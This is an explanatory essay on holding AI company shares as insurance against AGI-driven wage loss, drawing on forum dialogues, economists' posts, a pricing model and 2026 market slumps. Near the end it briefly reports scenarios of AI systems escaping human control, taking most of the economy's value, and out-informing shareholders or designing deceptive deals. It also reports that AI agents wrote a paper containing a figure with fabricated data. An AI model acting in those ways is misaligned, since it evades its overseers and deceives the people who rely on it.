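# Owning AI company shares as a hedge against AGI and job automation

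## How AI shares could insure a worker's income, and who recommends them

Some people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to replace much human work buy shares in AI companies so that their savings will rise if their wages fall. They invest in chipmakers such as Nvidia, cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon and, where they can, AI laboratories. Most of them are preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people now do for pay. Users of internet forums about AI risk were exchanging lists of such shares by 2022, and in 2026 well-known economists and columnists argued publicly over what people with strong views about AI should own.

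### Human capital and the case for a hedge

Most workers' largest asset is their future pay. Economists call the present value of that pay *human capital*. It is the lump sum today that would be worth as much as all the wages still to come, with later years counting for less. Someone who earns $100,000 a year, has 25 years left to work and discounts future pay at 4% a year has human capital of about $1.56 million. If they also have $200,000 in savings, almost nine-tenths of their wealth is in one asset, which they cannot sell or spread across several employers.

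AGI threatens a worker's income because it lets capital replace labour. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), describes AI as making capital "a more and more general substitute for labour". A firm that used to pay a person for mental work pays for software running in a data centre instead. Income moves from workers to the owners of the machines, which economists call displacement. A worker who already owns some of the machines through shares loses wages, but the shares gain value. This makes the shares a hedge, a holding that gains value in the situations where something else you depend on loses it.

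An index fund, which holds all the shares in a market in proportion to each company's market value, already includes many AI companies. People who want more exposure to AI can tilt, which means holding more of some shares than their weight in the whole market. They do so for two reasons, which people often confuse.

One is the belief that the market underrates AI. Buying shares for this reason is an attempt to beat the market, which requires seeing something that other buyers missed. Anyone who accepts market efficiency, the view that prices already reflect public information, will doubt that this can work except by luck.

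A worker can also buy AI shares as insurance against losing her wage if AI succeeds, which can make sense even if the market has priced AI correctly. Suppose there is one chance in five that AI takes her job, and that moving $60,000 from an index fund into AI shares would then leave her $120,000 better off. In the other four cases AI disappoints, she keeps her job, and the move costs her $30,000. On average she gains nothing, since a fifth of $120,000 equals four-fifths of $30,000. She may still want the shares, because she would gain the $120,000 when she has no salary and lose the $30,000 when she has one. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though it loses them money on average. If enough workers buy AI shares as insurance, they may drive up the price, an effect that the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen has modelled in a paper summarised by Huxiu's *AI时代的权益陷阱* (2026).

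The argument that share prices already reflect AI is a strong reason not to buy AI shares as a bet on higher returns, but a much weaker reason not to buy them as insurance against lost income. The insurance does carry basis risk, which means the shares may not pay off when the worker loses income.

### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. A worker earns $100,000 a year and has saved $200,000. She moves $60,000 (30%) of her savings from an index fund into AI shares and leaves the other $140,000 where it was. Four things might happen.

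| State | Her wage | AI shares | Index fund | Savings with the tilt | Savings without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Automation | Falls by $60,000 a year | Rise fourfold | Doubles | $520,000 | $400,000 | +$120,000 |
| B. Nothing unusual | Unchanged | +30% | +30% | $260,000 | $260,000 | $0 |
| C. Job lost, AI shares disappoint | Job goes | −50% | +10% | $184,000 | $220,000 | −$36,000 |
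| D. Crash and recession | Job goes | −60% | −30% | $122,000 | $140,000 | −$18,000 |

The gain from the tilt, shown in the last column, equals total savings, times the fraction moved into AI shares, times the difference between the return on AI shares and the return on the index. In state A that is $200,000 × 0.3 × (300% − 100%), or $120,000, which replaces two years of the lost wages. The tilt helps only when AI shares beat the index, so it adds nothing in a year when both rise by the same percentage.

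States C and D are basis risk. In C, employers automate her job, but the profit goes to companies she didn't pick, such as a firm that never listed its shares or ordinary businesses that buy cheap AI from suppliers in a price war. In D, she loses her job to a recession, and AI shares fall further than the rest because they had risen further. Sharp falls of this sort are easy to find. The economist Tyler Cowen noted that Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, lost $35 billion within two weeks in July 2026. The Nasdaq index had dropped 8% from its October peak when Kotlikoff (2026) warned of worse in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*. In both C and D, the hedge fails while the worker is looking for a job, and she would have done better to leave her money where it was.

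Even in the good case, the tilt toward AI shares offsets only a small part of her lost pay. Her savings gain $320,000 in state A, but $200,000 of that would have come from the plain index fund, so the tilt adds $120,000. If the pay cut lasts for the rest of her 25 working years, its present value is about $940,000 at the same 4% discount rate, and the tilt covers roughly an eighth of it. If she had put all her savings into AI shares, the extra gain over the index fund would have been $400,000, still less than half of the loss.

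If she had $20,000 in savings instead of $200,000, the same tilt would earn an extra $12,000 in state A, about ten weeks of the lost wages. Young workers and low earners have the most to insure, but they have the least savings to invest because nearly all their wealth is in human capital.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* makes a more optimistic case for small savings, pointing out that if the economy grew a hundredfold, a $25,000 shareholding today would become $2.5 million. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes growth fifty times larger than the doubling in state A and a saver who can wait for it. Someone who loses their job in the second year of the transition and has to sell their shares to pay the rent will no longer own them when the economy has grown that much.

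### What four LessWrong writers said they would buy

The most detailed public discussion of how to build such a portfolio is *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, a 2023 dialogue that Oliver Habryka, Will Eden and colleagues published on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Habryka, who runs the site, asked the questions. The others were Eden, an early-stage biotech investor with a background in economics; Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had traded at Jane Street Capital; and Noah Kreutter, who had about four years of experience in quantitative finance. All of them said they were not giving investment advice. They touched on when money would matter after AGI and on the ethics of making money from it, but mostly discussed which investments to hold.

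Eden favoured a broad index fund. He reasoned that AGI would make the whole economy grow very fast, in parts of it nobody could name beforehand. A broad fund would capture the winners automatically, because their weight in the fund rises as they grow, while the losers' weight shrinks towards zero. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, but a listed company might buy one of them, and the fund would own shares in the buyer. Eden was also open to a fund of semiconductor or raw-materials shares. He thought single companies were very risky for anyone not watching them closely.

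Habryka found this too cautious. He believed AI would be a much bigger deal than market prices implied, and he wanted to make "a somewhat concentrated bet" on it with 20% to 40% of his portfolio. He would accept losing nearly all of that money in about half of possible futures if it captured the gains in the rest. In the terms used above, this is a bet to beat the market, and he did not base it on his wages.

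Kreutter thought the shares worth a large holding were TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips), Microsoft, Google, Amazon, ASML (the Dutch maker of the machines that print chips) and Nvidia. Mowshowitz was also happy with individual shares. He thought 5% in Google was certainly fine for a 28-year-old and 10% was not unreasonable. He avoided TSMC because of the geopolitical risk, even if the market had priced that risk properly.

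Kreutter's answer to the TSMC problem was to buy call options, which pay off if a share rises above a set price. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a share trades at $100 and that $4 buys the right to purchase it for $150 at any time in the next three years. If the share reaches $300, the option is worth $150, more than 37 times what it cost. If the share never rises above $150, the buyer loses only the $4. Call options therefore let a worker with small savings gain a lot from a boom while risking little money. Kreutter favoured calls with several years to run, partly because American tax law taxes gains on them more lightly and partly because he thought option prices were too low given how much shares would move.

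The others were warier. Mowshowitz pointed to the wide gap between buying and selling prices for options, the taxes and the odd edge cases, and said he would hesitate to use options for AI unless he expected events to move quickly. Habryka once kept a practice portfolio on a website, and a bet against one company grew to more than 60% of it. He stopped looking for two months, the options expired, and the position went to zero. Eden worried about borrowing to buy shares, which can lose an investor more than their original stake. If AGI pushed short-term interest rates to 50%, an investor who had borrowed as much as they put in themselves would pay half their own money in interest every year. A sudden crash could also leave them in debt to their broker.

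The participants expected fast growth to raise interest rates, because demand for capital to fund profitable new projects would let lenders charge more. Existing long-term bonds would then lose value, since they keep paying the old, lower rate. Kreutter was betting against these bonds, while Eden would only have avoided them and kept any cash in short-term securities. A bet against bonds can fail even if the forecast is right, because an investor who bets too early may run out of money before it comes true.

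The insurance argument appears in the dialogue, but it is more about careers than shares. Kreutter said that most readers' most important asset was probably their career, and that they should not count on a long one. He advised them to skip graduate school, avoid jobs that pay off only after years of building credentials, and "front-load earnings as much as possible". Eden added that anyone who expected AGI to arrive soon and eliminate most jobs should not assume any later income from work. Neither calculated how large a shareholding would offset a given loss of wages.

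Habryka's final plan was to put about half his portfolio in broad index funds, 20% in a technology or AI fund, 3% to 5% in each of Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, Google, ASML and Amazon, and 2% to 5% in long-dated calls. The other three seemed to think it reasonable. The AI part adds up to between 40% and 55%, which is more than he had set out to bet, and the broad funds also own most of the same companies. Choosing the AI fund was also difficult, because the largest holdings of one the group looked up included Splunk, a software company, and MicroStrategy, which is best known for owning bitcoin.

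People had been suggesting much of this for a while. Habryka shared an earlier list by the investor Peter McCluskey, which ranged from chip-equipment makers to solar panels and firms that build power grids. In late 2022, EA Forum users were recommending TSMC, Google, Samsung, Nvidia and ASML. Around the same time, *How to hedge investment portfolio against AI risk*, a short question on the same forum, raised the concern that a fund of America's 500 largest listed companies would be a poor hedge if new AI firms outcompeted the old ones. The concern is reasonable, since someone who foresaw in the 1960s how much operating systems would matter could not have bought shares in Microsoft, which did not exist until 1975.

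Advice outside the forums is more cautious. *How to Invest for a Post-AGI World*, a post on the personal-finance blog Of Dollars And Data, accepts that a reader who is sure AGI will replace everyone may as well "own the damn robots", but warns that the strategy could be disastrous if AGI never comes or costs too much to run.

### Cowen, Yglesias and the put option

Cowen, who teaches at George Mason University, had been asking people who think AI may kill everyone why they did not bet against the market. In 2026 the journalist Tom Chivers replied that betting on a fall would be a terrible idea because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously. In the unlikely event that AI killed everybody, he added, the winnings would be useless.

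Cowen answered in August in the Marginal Revolution post *Mistakes in financial economics*. He recommended put options, which pay if a price drops below a set level, and specifically cheap ones that pay only after a very large drop. A worried person could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them, keep everything else in shares, and write the money off as a mistaken insurance policy if the disaster never came. He argued that many of the bad scenarios pass through a stage of alarm and catastrophe, long before the end, when the puts would pay out. He called the AI shares that worried people do own "easy bets", because a buyer who is totally wrong about AI can still expect a normal return for the risk.

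Yglesias (2026) took this up the following month in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. He was struck that the investment advice he had received from AI safety people was mostly bullish. They had told him to buy Nvidia, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock, which he did not. Some recommended large holdings of call options on index funds. He thinks this advice follows from their beliefs that AI will become transformative and that it then has some real chance of causing human extinction. The second belief drives their views on policy, but the first matters most for share prices. AI optimists share that first belief, so the people who disagree with safety advocates about investing are those who think AI is a bubble.

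Cowen is right that owning shares does not show whether someone fears AI or welcomes it, and Yglesias half concedes this when he calls the overlap with optimism "a little embarrassing". Schrager (2026), in *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, describes herself as an AI optimist who has backed that view with an index fund, and someone who fears extinction could own the same fund. Owning shares is consistent with that fear if the most likely path to disaster runs through several years of record profits. Put options also expire, so someone who expects a catastrophe at an unknown date in the next fifteen years would have to keep buying them, at a total cost of $75,000 to $150,000 on Cowen's figures. That person would collect only if markets fell far enough while there was still time to spend the money.

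A worker insuring a wage has a different problem from either of them, because she wants to protect her income rather than show what she believes. She fears state A, where AI works, profits soar and her salary shrinks. A put on the market would expire worthless in that state, so she needs something that rises. The put would help her in state D, where shares crash and a recession takes her job, so a cautious worker might want a little of both, which is close to Cowen's recipe of puts plus a portfolio of shares. But the puts are expensive. At $5,000 to $10,000 a year, they would take 5% to 10% of her salary before tax, and with only $20,000 saved, she would use up all her savings in two to four years.

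### Earning more while the wage lasts

Cowen advises workers to earn more now. In *Why you should work much harder RIGHT NOW* (Marginal Revolution, March 2026), he argues that if strong AI will lower the value of your human capital, you should work harder now because your present wage is high compared with your future one. If AI might raise that value instead, you should work harder to learn how to use it. He adds that the money might buy "the proper capital and land assets". He therefore recommends long positions as a place for savings, although he dismisses them as proof of belief.

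Cowen says he follows this advice himself, telling an audience in *Human life in a post AGI world* that he was much busier because of AI and working much harder. Fortune (2026) reported him saying in May that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. The argument still applies if only a particular person's work will pay less. It also requires a job in which more effort brings more pay, and Cowen admits that many jobs are not like that. A nurse on a fixed salary with no overtime, for example, cannot earn more now to make up for lower pay in the next decade.

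For workers who can afford it, saving more has an advantage over tilting further toward AI shares. On the invented figures, each additional $10,000 split 70–30 between the index fund and AI shares becomes $26,000 in state A. In state D, where the tilt loses money, the worker still has $6,100 that they would not otherwise have had.

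## Whether the hedge is overpriced, and whether it pays when jobs are lost

### What an index fund and a fair price already give her

A worker who owns an ordinary index fund already has a large stake in AI. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, technology shares in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell by a little over 3.8% and the whole index fell by 1.47%. If the other shares were flat on average, technology made up almost two-fifths of the index. This is only a rough guide to AI's weight, because the technology sector includes software firms that AI may hurt and leaves out Amazon and Alphabet. Still, someone with $200,000 in an S&P 500 fund probably has more than $70,000 in technology before buying any extra AI shares.

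People who believe in market efficiency would tell her to stop there, since the fund already holds the winners, as Eden argued on LessWrong. Knowing that AI matters gives her no advantage, because everyone who trades Nvidia shares knows it too. Suppose investors think a share has an even chance of being worth $180 or $20 in a few years. Ignoring interest, it will trade at about $100. A buyer who is sure that AI is important, but knows the odds no better than other investors, should expect to break even. To expect a profit, she must think the $180 outcome is more likely than they do, and be right. That means judging which companies will keep the profits from AI and how soon, as well as what the technology can do. A tilt also adds risk that she could avoid by holding everything, and an efficient market doesn't reward avoidable risk.

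This is a very good argument against betting on AI, but it matters much less to a worker buying the shares as insurance, because she can accept breaking even on average if she gets the $180 when she has lost her job.

She could still buy too late, because share prices move when investors' expectations change, which may happen years before employers act and wages move. If investors are already nearly certain of automation when she buys, she will pay close to $180 and gain almost nothing when the layoffs come. She may also pay more than a fair price, because other people want the same protection.

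### What the insurance costs in Chen's model

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models what happens to prices when many people want this insurance at once. A typical household earns wages and buys listed shares, while a group of AI owners holds restricted equity, meaning shares the public cannot buy, such as founders' stakes and shares in unlisted companies. Some of the firms that will displace workers may not exist yet, so nobody can buy their shares.

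In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the baseline, the jump raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times what it did before, a fall of 25%.

Listed AI shares do well in this event. They go from paying 15% of all dividends to paying 32%, and total dividends grow by 50%, so their dividends grow 3.2-fold. Dividends on other shares grow only 1.2-fold. The household would prefer to own the restricted equity, which could cover its whole loss, but it can't, so it bids up the price of listed AI shares.

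How far it bids them up depends on how much more a dollar matters to a poorer household. With the level of risk aversion that Chen assumes, a dollar after the event is worth about as much as $3.16 before it, which is (1 ÷ 0.75)⁴. The table gives the resulting price-dividend ratios (share price divided by a year's dividends), assuming no risk of human extinction. The last two columns are calculated from these ratios. In a year without the event, prices and dividends both grow by 2%, so the return is 1.02 × (1 + 1/ratio) − 1.

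| Yearly chance of the event | Ratio, AI shares | Ratio, other shares | Return without the event, AI shares | Return without the event, other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 11.8% | 12.4% |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 5.8% | 9.7% |

The gap between the last two columns is the insurance premium. At a 1% yearly chance of the event, it is nearly four percentage points, or about $2,300 a year on the $60,000 that the worker in the earlier example moved into AI shares. Chen's equations imply that if the event happens, AI shares return about 150% that year and other shares about 32%, so her $60,000 would earn roughly $72,000 more in AI shares than in other shares. She therefore pays about $3 for each dollar she can expect to collect. The typical household accepts this price because a dollar is worth three times as much to the household after the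 event as before.

Someone who stands to lose less from automation than the typical household, such as a retired civil servant with a secure pension, would do better to hold a smaller proportion of AI shares than the index does, in effect selling the insurance to others. A programmer who could lose her whole salary might be glad to buy it.

AI agents generated the paper, apart from its preface and most of one appendix, which Chen wrote. Chen reports that early drafts contained a figure with fabricated data, which later rounds of checking removed, and that a proposition about households blocking AI development is wrong as written. Neither problem affects the ratios above, which follow from the model's equations. The bigger problem is that all the parameters are assumptions. The premium almost disappears if the yearly chance is 0.1%, and nobody knows whether the true chance is closer to 0.1%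 or 1%.

The paper's market data cannot settle this. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the model. But it could also have risen more because technology profits grew faster or because investors were too optimistic. Chen's paper calls the comparison imperfect, partly because the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

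### How closely AI shares follow AI progress

A fairly priced hedge is still of little use if its value doesn't rise with the loss. Correlation measures how closely two things move together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Between 2008 and 2021, a world index of chip shares had a correlation of only 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks. The S&P 500's correlation was 0.15, so choosing chipmakers added almost nothing. The chip shares had higher correlations with growth in the size of AI models, up to 0.52, but the S&P 500's were almost as high. With so few years of data, all these numbers could be well off. A correlation of 0.3 looks like a generous guess for a simple basket of AI shares.

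With a correlation of 0.3, even the best-sized hedge removes very little risk. It can remove a share of the variance equal to the square of the correlation, or 9%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from their average, so the standard deviation falls by only about 5%. If AI progress typically made someone's finances swing by $10,000 a year, the hedge would reduce the swing to about $9,540, or to about $8,660 if the correlation were 0.5.

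These figures compare shares with AI progress, which a donor to AI safety work might want to hedge. A worker needs shares that rise when she loses wages, and her wage losses are only loosely correlated with AI progress. Suppose that correlation is 0.5, and that shares are connected to her losses only through AI progress. Since the correlation between shares and AI progress is 0.3, the correlation between shares and her losses is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the hedge removes about 2% of the variance in her losses.

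A good reply is that correlations from ordinary years may not predict much about an extraordinary one. In Chen's model, AI shares don't look like a hedge until the singularity arrives, and then they pay far more than other shares. Someone who measured the correlation beforehand would wrongly conclude that they were useless as a hedge. But this reply also means that the belief that AI shares would soar rests on theory rather than evidence, because AI has not yet replaced workers on that scale.

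Concentrating a portfolio in AI shares makes its returns swing more, which reduces compound growth even when the average yearly return is the same. A portfolio that gains 15% and then loses 15% ends up 2.3% down, while one that gains 30% and then loses 30% ends up 9% down. Compound growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance. If the whole market has a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) of 15% and grows at a compound 5% a year, its average return is 5% + 0.15²/2, or about 6.1%. An AI portfolio with the same average return and a volatility of 30% would grow at 6.1% − 0.30²/2, or about 1.6%. Over 25 years, $60,000 would become about $203,000 in the market and $90,000 in the AI portfolio.

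That comparison makes the hedge look worse by assuming that investors get no extra return for the extra risk and that all the money is in AI shares. If a worker instead moves 30% of her savings into AI shares, and their correlation with the rest is 0.8, the volatility of her savings rises from 15% to about 18.5% and compound growth falls from 5% to about 4.4%. She can probably tolerate that, though any premium of the kind Chen describes would be an additional cost.

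### The July losses at Situational Awareness

AI shares came under strain twice in 2026. The hedge fund Situational Awareness was the best-known bet on fast AI progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, launched it in 2024. It was up 439% for the year by the end of June 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *The Big Lesson from the Implosion* (Kim, 2026). It then lost 67% in July, according to a letter to investors reported by Reuters (Sen and Saini, 2026).

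The 67% loss seems to cover the whole fund, although CTech's *25-year-old AI investor’s $16 billion bet hits a brutal reality check* applies it only to the fund's public shares. An investment of $100 that grew by 439% and then lost 67% would be worth $178, which is close to the 80% gain for the year given in the letter.

Much of the damage came from borrowing. Aschenbrenner had bought shares in data-centre and chip companies, bet against software firms, and borrowed to enlarge both positions. Kim cites a CNBC report of leverage as high as four times. An investor with $100 of their own and $300 of borrowed money loses the full $100 if the shares fall by 25%, and lenders demand more cash well before that point. When the fund's lenders demanded more in July, it sold most of its public shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund. Many AI shares rose by 15% to 25% as news of the sale spread. An owner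 without debt could have waited for the rebound, unless she had to sell to pay rent.

Kim concludes that the stock picks were sound and the leverage was the mistake, since several of the fund's favourite shares had more than doubled on average that year. That convincingly explains the forced sale, but the AI shares themselves also fell sharply. The Free Press reports that most of those the fund favoured fell by more than 30% in two weeks, while the software shares it had bet against rose by a similar amount. A worker who owned only the AI shares, with no debt, would have lost about a third of the money invested in them in those two weeks.

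### The November sell-off

AI shares fell hard again in the autumn. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq dropped 5.28% and the S&P 500 3.7% on 20 November. The S&P 500 was then in a correction, more than 10% below its recent high. Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the US financial regulator was examining its accounts, and Anthropic fell 8.5% on its second day as a listed company.

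Investors who held extra chip shares lost considerably more that day. The Philadelphia index of chip shares fell 10.73%, according to *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심* (이, 2026). A worker with $200,000 in an S&P 500 fund would have lost about $7,400, or about $11,600 if she had moved $60,000 of it into a fund that tracked the chip index.

Prices had partly recovered by early December but fell again on 4 December, when the S&P 500 closed at 7,297, about 5.6% above its level on 20 November and at least 5% below its high. Reuters' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (The Straits Times, 2026) linked that day's fall to a report that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late and to news that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) described wider doubts about whether AI profits would justify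 the spending on chips and data centres. Most shares outside technology rose that day, so a broad fund did better than one holding only technology shares.

None of these worries was that AI would stop improving. OpenAI had just released GPT-6.2, and Nvidia and Amazon both unveiled new models at the start of December. In 2024, some owners of AI shares had warned that prices could crash while the technology kept advancing, if revenue merely grew more slowly than investors hoped. A worker who buys AI shares is insuring against what AI can do, but the share price also depends on interest rates, accounting, competition and company spending.

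The sell-off is weaker evidence about whether the shares would pay out in a wave of job losses, because no such wave occurred. US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, the lowest since January 2025. Employers did cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, and an ING economist quoted by Xinhua said unemployment fell mainly because people left the workforce. But most people who held AI shares as protection against losing their wages were still earning them. It is normal to lose money on insurance in a month without a claim, and a few bad weeks cannot show what the shares would do if employers replaced millions of workers.

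They do show what a worker would face if she lost her job for some other reason during an AI slump, as in state D of the worked example. Government bonds would have served her better then, although the LessWrong writers wanted to avoid long-term bonds or bet against them. Bond prices rose on both 20 November and 4 December as investors looked for safety.

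## Whether shares would keep their value and be honoured after AGI

### When money is worth having

In the 2023 LessWrong dialogue, Mowshowitz asked in which futures having money would do you a lot of good. A large portfolio is no use if everyone dies. A revolution or very high taxes could wipe out old fortunes, and people may not need savings in a world of plenty. Mowshowitz wanted investments that pay off in the other futures, especially those in which people without capital get left behind. Kreutter agreed that an investor has to assume things will get "weird but not too weird".

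OpenAI once gave its investors a similar warning. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* quotes the company as saying it would be hard to predict "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", and heise online's *Investments are donations* adds that OpenAI told investors to think of their money as a donation. The warning concerned OpenAI Global, LLC, and was given before the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The warning is weak evidence about the future, because companies have legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of.

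Mowshowitz's question can be turned into a rule. For each future she thinks possible, a worker multiplies four numbers, and then adds up the results:

probability × payout × chance the claim is honoured × how much an extra dollar helps

The table applies this to the earlier break-even bet, in which there is a one-in-five chance that AI takes her job. If it does, moving $60,000 into AI shares leaves her $120,000 better off. Otherwise, the move costs her $30,000. An extra dollar counts as 1 while she has a job and as 3 after she loses it. The 3 is close to the figure in Chen's model, and the other numbers are invented.

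| Future | Chance | Extra money from the tilt | Chance the claim is honoured | Value of an extra dollar | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job lost, ownership works as now | 8% | $120,000 | 100% | 3 | $28,800 |
| The state taxes away or seizes the gains | 3% | $120,000 | 25% | 3 | $2,700 |
| Abundance or a public income | 4% | $120,000 | 100% | 0.1 | $480 |
| AI systems or insiders take most of the value | 2% | $30,000 | 100% | 3 | $1,800 |
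| Managers withhold profits and small owners can't stop them | 1% | $120,000 | 50% | 3 | $1,800 |
| Everyone dies | 2% | $0 | 0% | 0 | $0 |
| AI disappoints, she keeps her job | 80% | −$30,000 | 100% | 1 | −$24,000 |

If the shares always paid and the money always helped, the scenarios in which AI takes her job would contribute $72,000. The five kinds of failure reduce that to about $35,600. Her loss if AI disappoints is unchanged, so the tilt is still worth having, but its net benefit falls from $48,000 to about $11,600.

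On these numbers, she should buy only if the shares pay out and money is useful in more than a third of the futures where AI takes her job, so buying could still make sense if the hedge failed in half of them. In Chen's model, where she pays about $3 for each dollar she can expect to collect, any doubt about payment that the price doesn't already reflect would make the shares a bad purchase.

### Extinction and abundance

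Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

If everybody dies, AI shares do no worse than an index fund. But a higher risk of extinction makes AI shares less likely to pay off, without making AI less likely to disappoint. Chen shows how this affects prices if there is a 1% yearly chance of a singularity. When the chance that a singularity kills everyone rises from zero to 20%, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5, and that of other shares from 13.3 to 12.0. The yearly insurance premium on the worker's $60,000 falls only from about $2,300 to about $2,100.

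Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a broader case against saving for life after AGI. In LessWrong comments on L Rudolf L's December 2024 essay about capital as a substitute for labour, quoted earlier, he explained that when he says money won't matter after AGI, he means that saving now to spend then is a bad strategy. He argues that the new economy might run on commands instead of prices, and that war, or AI systems that escape human control, could break the link between what people owned before and what they own afterwards. Even if savings survive, a little wealth may be enough to buy everything people want for themselves. A comparison from the same discussion is that moving from a cheap apartment to a nice house improves your life more than owning a whole planet instead of half of one.

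Another commenter replied that people making personal plans can mostly ignore futures where everyone dies soon, unless those are the most likely, and should prepare for futures where their choices matter. L Rudolf L accepted much of Kokotajlo's list, thought a command economy was plausible but not the most likely outcome, and would advise an ordinary person to put social connections ahead of money.

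Kokotajlo's argument is convincing about the distant future, but less so about the years just after a worker loses her job. If she is laid off six years before abundance or a generous public income arrives, she still has to pay rent in the meantime, and an extra dollar could help her more then than at any other time in her life. For shares to help her through those years, she must be able to sell them during the transition, whatever happens to money later.

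### Why ownership could matter more

L Rudolf L thinks money will buy more after AGI than it does now. Rich people currently struggle to turn money into results because they have to find, judge and persuade talented people. Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, for example, fell far behind SpaceX despite starting two years earlier. Once AI can do the work, anyone who can afford the chips would be able to run many copies of the best AI researcher. This would give owners more power and deprive workers of their main source of it.

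Many readers took this as advice to save, but L Rudolf L later added a note saying the main point was that labour-replacing AI gives society less reason to care about humans and further entrenches existing powers. Governments educate people and protect their freedoms partly because they need skilled workers, and that reason would disappear. This both strengthens and weakens the case for the hedge, because a worker would need shares more but would depend on a state with less reason to protect small shareholders.

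In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality has not grown without limit because machines have so far needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more hammers, the return on each hammer falls and the people who can use them earn more. If robots can use the hammers, they argue, owners can keep adding machines without bidding up wages, and nearly all income eventually goes to capital.

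They measure the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. The coefficient for American income is now 0.42 and might reach about 0.95 under full automation, because share ownership is so concentrated. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the listed shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. A house would be a poor substitute for shares, since an ordinary house doesn't help make chips, robots or energy.

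Trammell and Patel expect the dividends from an index fund to rise, but they note that share prices may fall. Higher interest rates could cause this. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 when the interest rate is 5%. If the dividend triples to $15 but the interest rate rises to 20%, the share is worth only $75. An owner who lives on the dividends then has three times the income, but one who has to sell the share, as the worker in the earlier example might, gets a quarter less than before.

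Someone hedging against job loss might also own the wrong companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel, who expect the fastest-growing AI companies to stay private for longer. They advise anyone who wants a meaningful share of future wealth to take unusually large risks, though they admit that most people who do this will go bust. This may suit people who care about their rank among the rich, but it is bad advice for anyone who would need the investment to pay rent after losing a job.

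In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that workers' share of income will fall to zero. He says that could happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital could grow forever without its return dropping too low to attract new savings. Land, energy or some other bottleneck could stop that growth, and so could rapid progress, because new chips make old ones obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return, each additional machine has to earn more than 33% a year, however many machines already exist.

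Albrecht thinks capital might end up with 60% or 70% of income instead of all of it. Workers would then have less lost income to insure against. If their share of income halved from 60% to 30% while the economy doubled, total wages would be unchanged. But a translator whose pay disappears would still need the hedge, even if nurses earn more. Obsolescence also reduces what shareholders receive, because a company whose chips lose 30% of their value each year must spend much of its revenue replacing them.

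### How owners could lose their place

A comment published with Trammell and Patel's essay objects that AI systems will probably end up owning the capital, rather than the heirs of today's rich. It cites the blogger Beren, who compares shareholders today to the European aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. They were also well placed to make the huge investments that factories and railways needed. Yet within a century or two they had lost most of their power, even in countries where nobody took their land by force.

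Beren thinks this happened because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Much of the growth went to new firms that landowners didn't own and couldn't easily judge, and some of those firms grew from a small loan by reinvesting their profits. An index fund also misses the early growth of new firms, because it holds companies only after they list. Managers also know more about a business than its shareholders do, and this gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that think faster than people.

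If existing owners kept 90% of their share of the economy each time it doubled in size, they would have 35% of their original share after ten doublings. But the economy would be 1,024 times larger, so they would be about 357 times richer. Beren accepts that people could live far better while losing nearly all their influence. A worker who bought shares to replace her wages could be satisfied with that, provided AI systems don't bid up the price of the land and energy she needs.

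Other LessWrong users questioned the comparison, pointing out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, though some replied that only a tiny fraction of the old landowning class remains. A more important objection is that industrialists worked for themselves, whereas AI systems that reliably follow instructions would work for their owners. If aristocrats had owned factories staffed only by people devoted to enriching them, they would probably have kept their position. Whether shareholders lose out in this way therefore depends mostly on whether people can control AI.

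Other people could also take owners' capital through complex schemes instead of force. A controlling group might have a company it owns buy out the other shareholders cheaply, or it might pay itself large salaries in place of dividends. The law forbids many such schemes, but a small shareholder has to notice and prove them, which would be harder if AI systems designed the deals and filled the internet with convincing fakes. Large pension funds that own the same shares would have the same reason to sue and far more money to do so, which gives small shareholders some protection.

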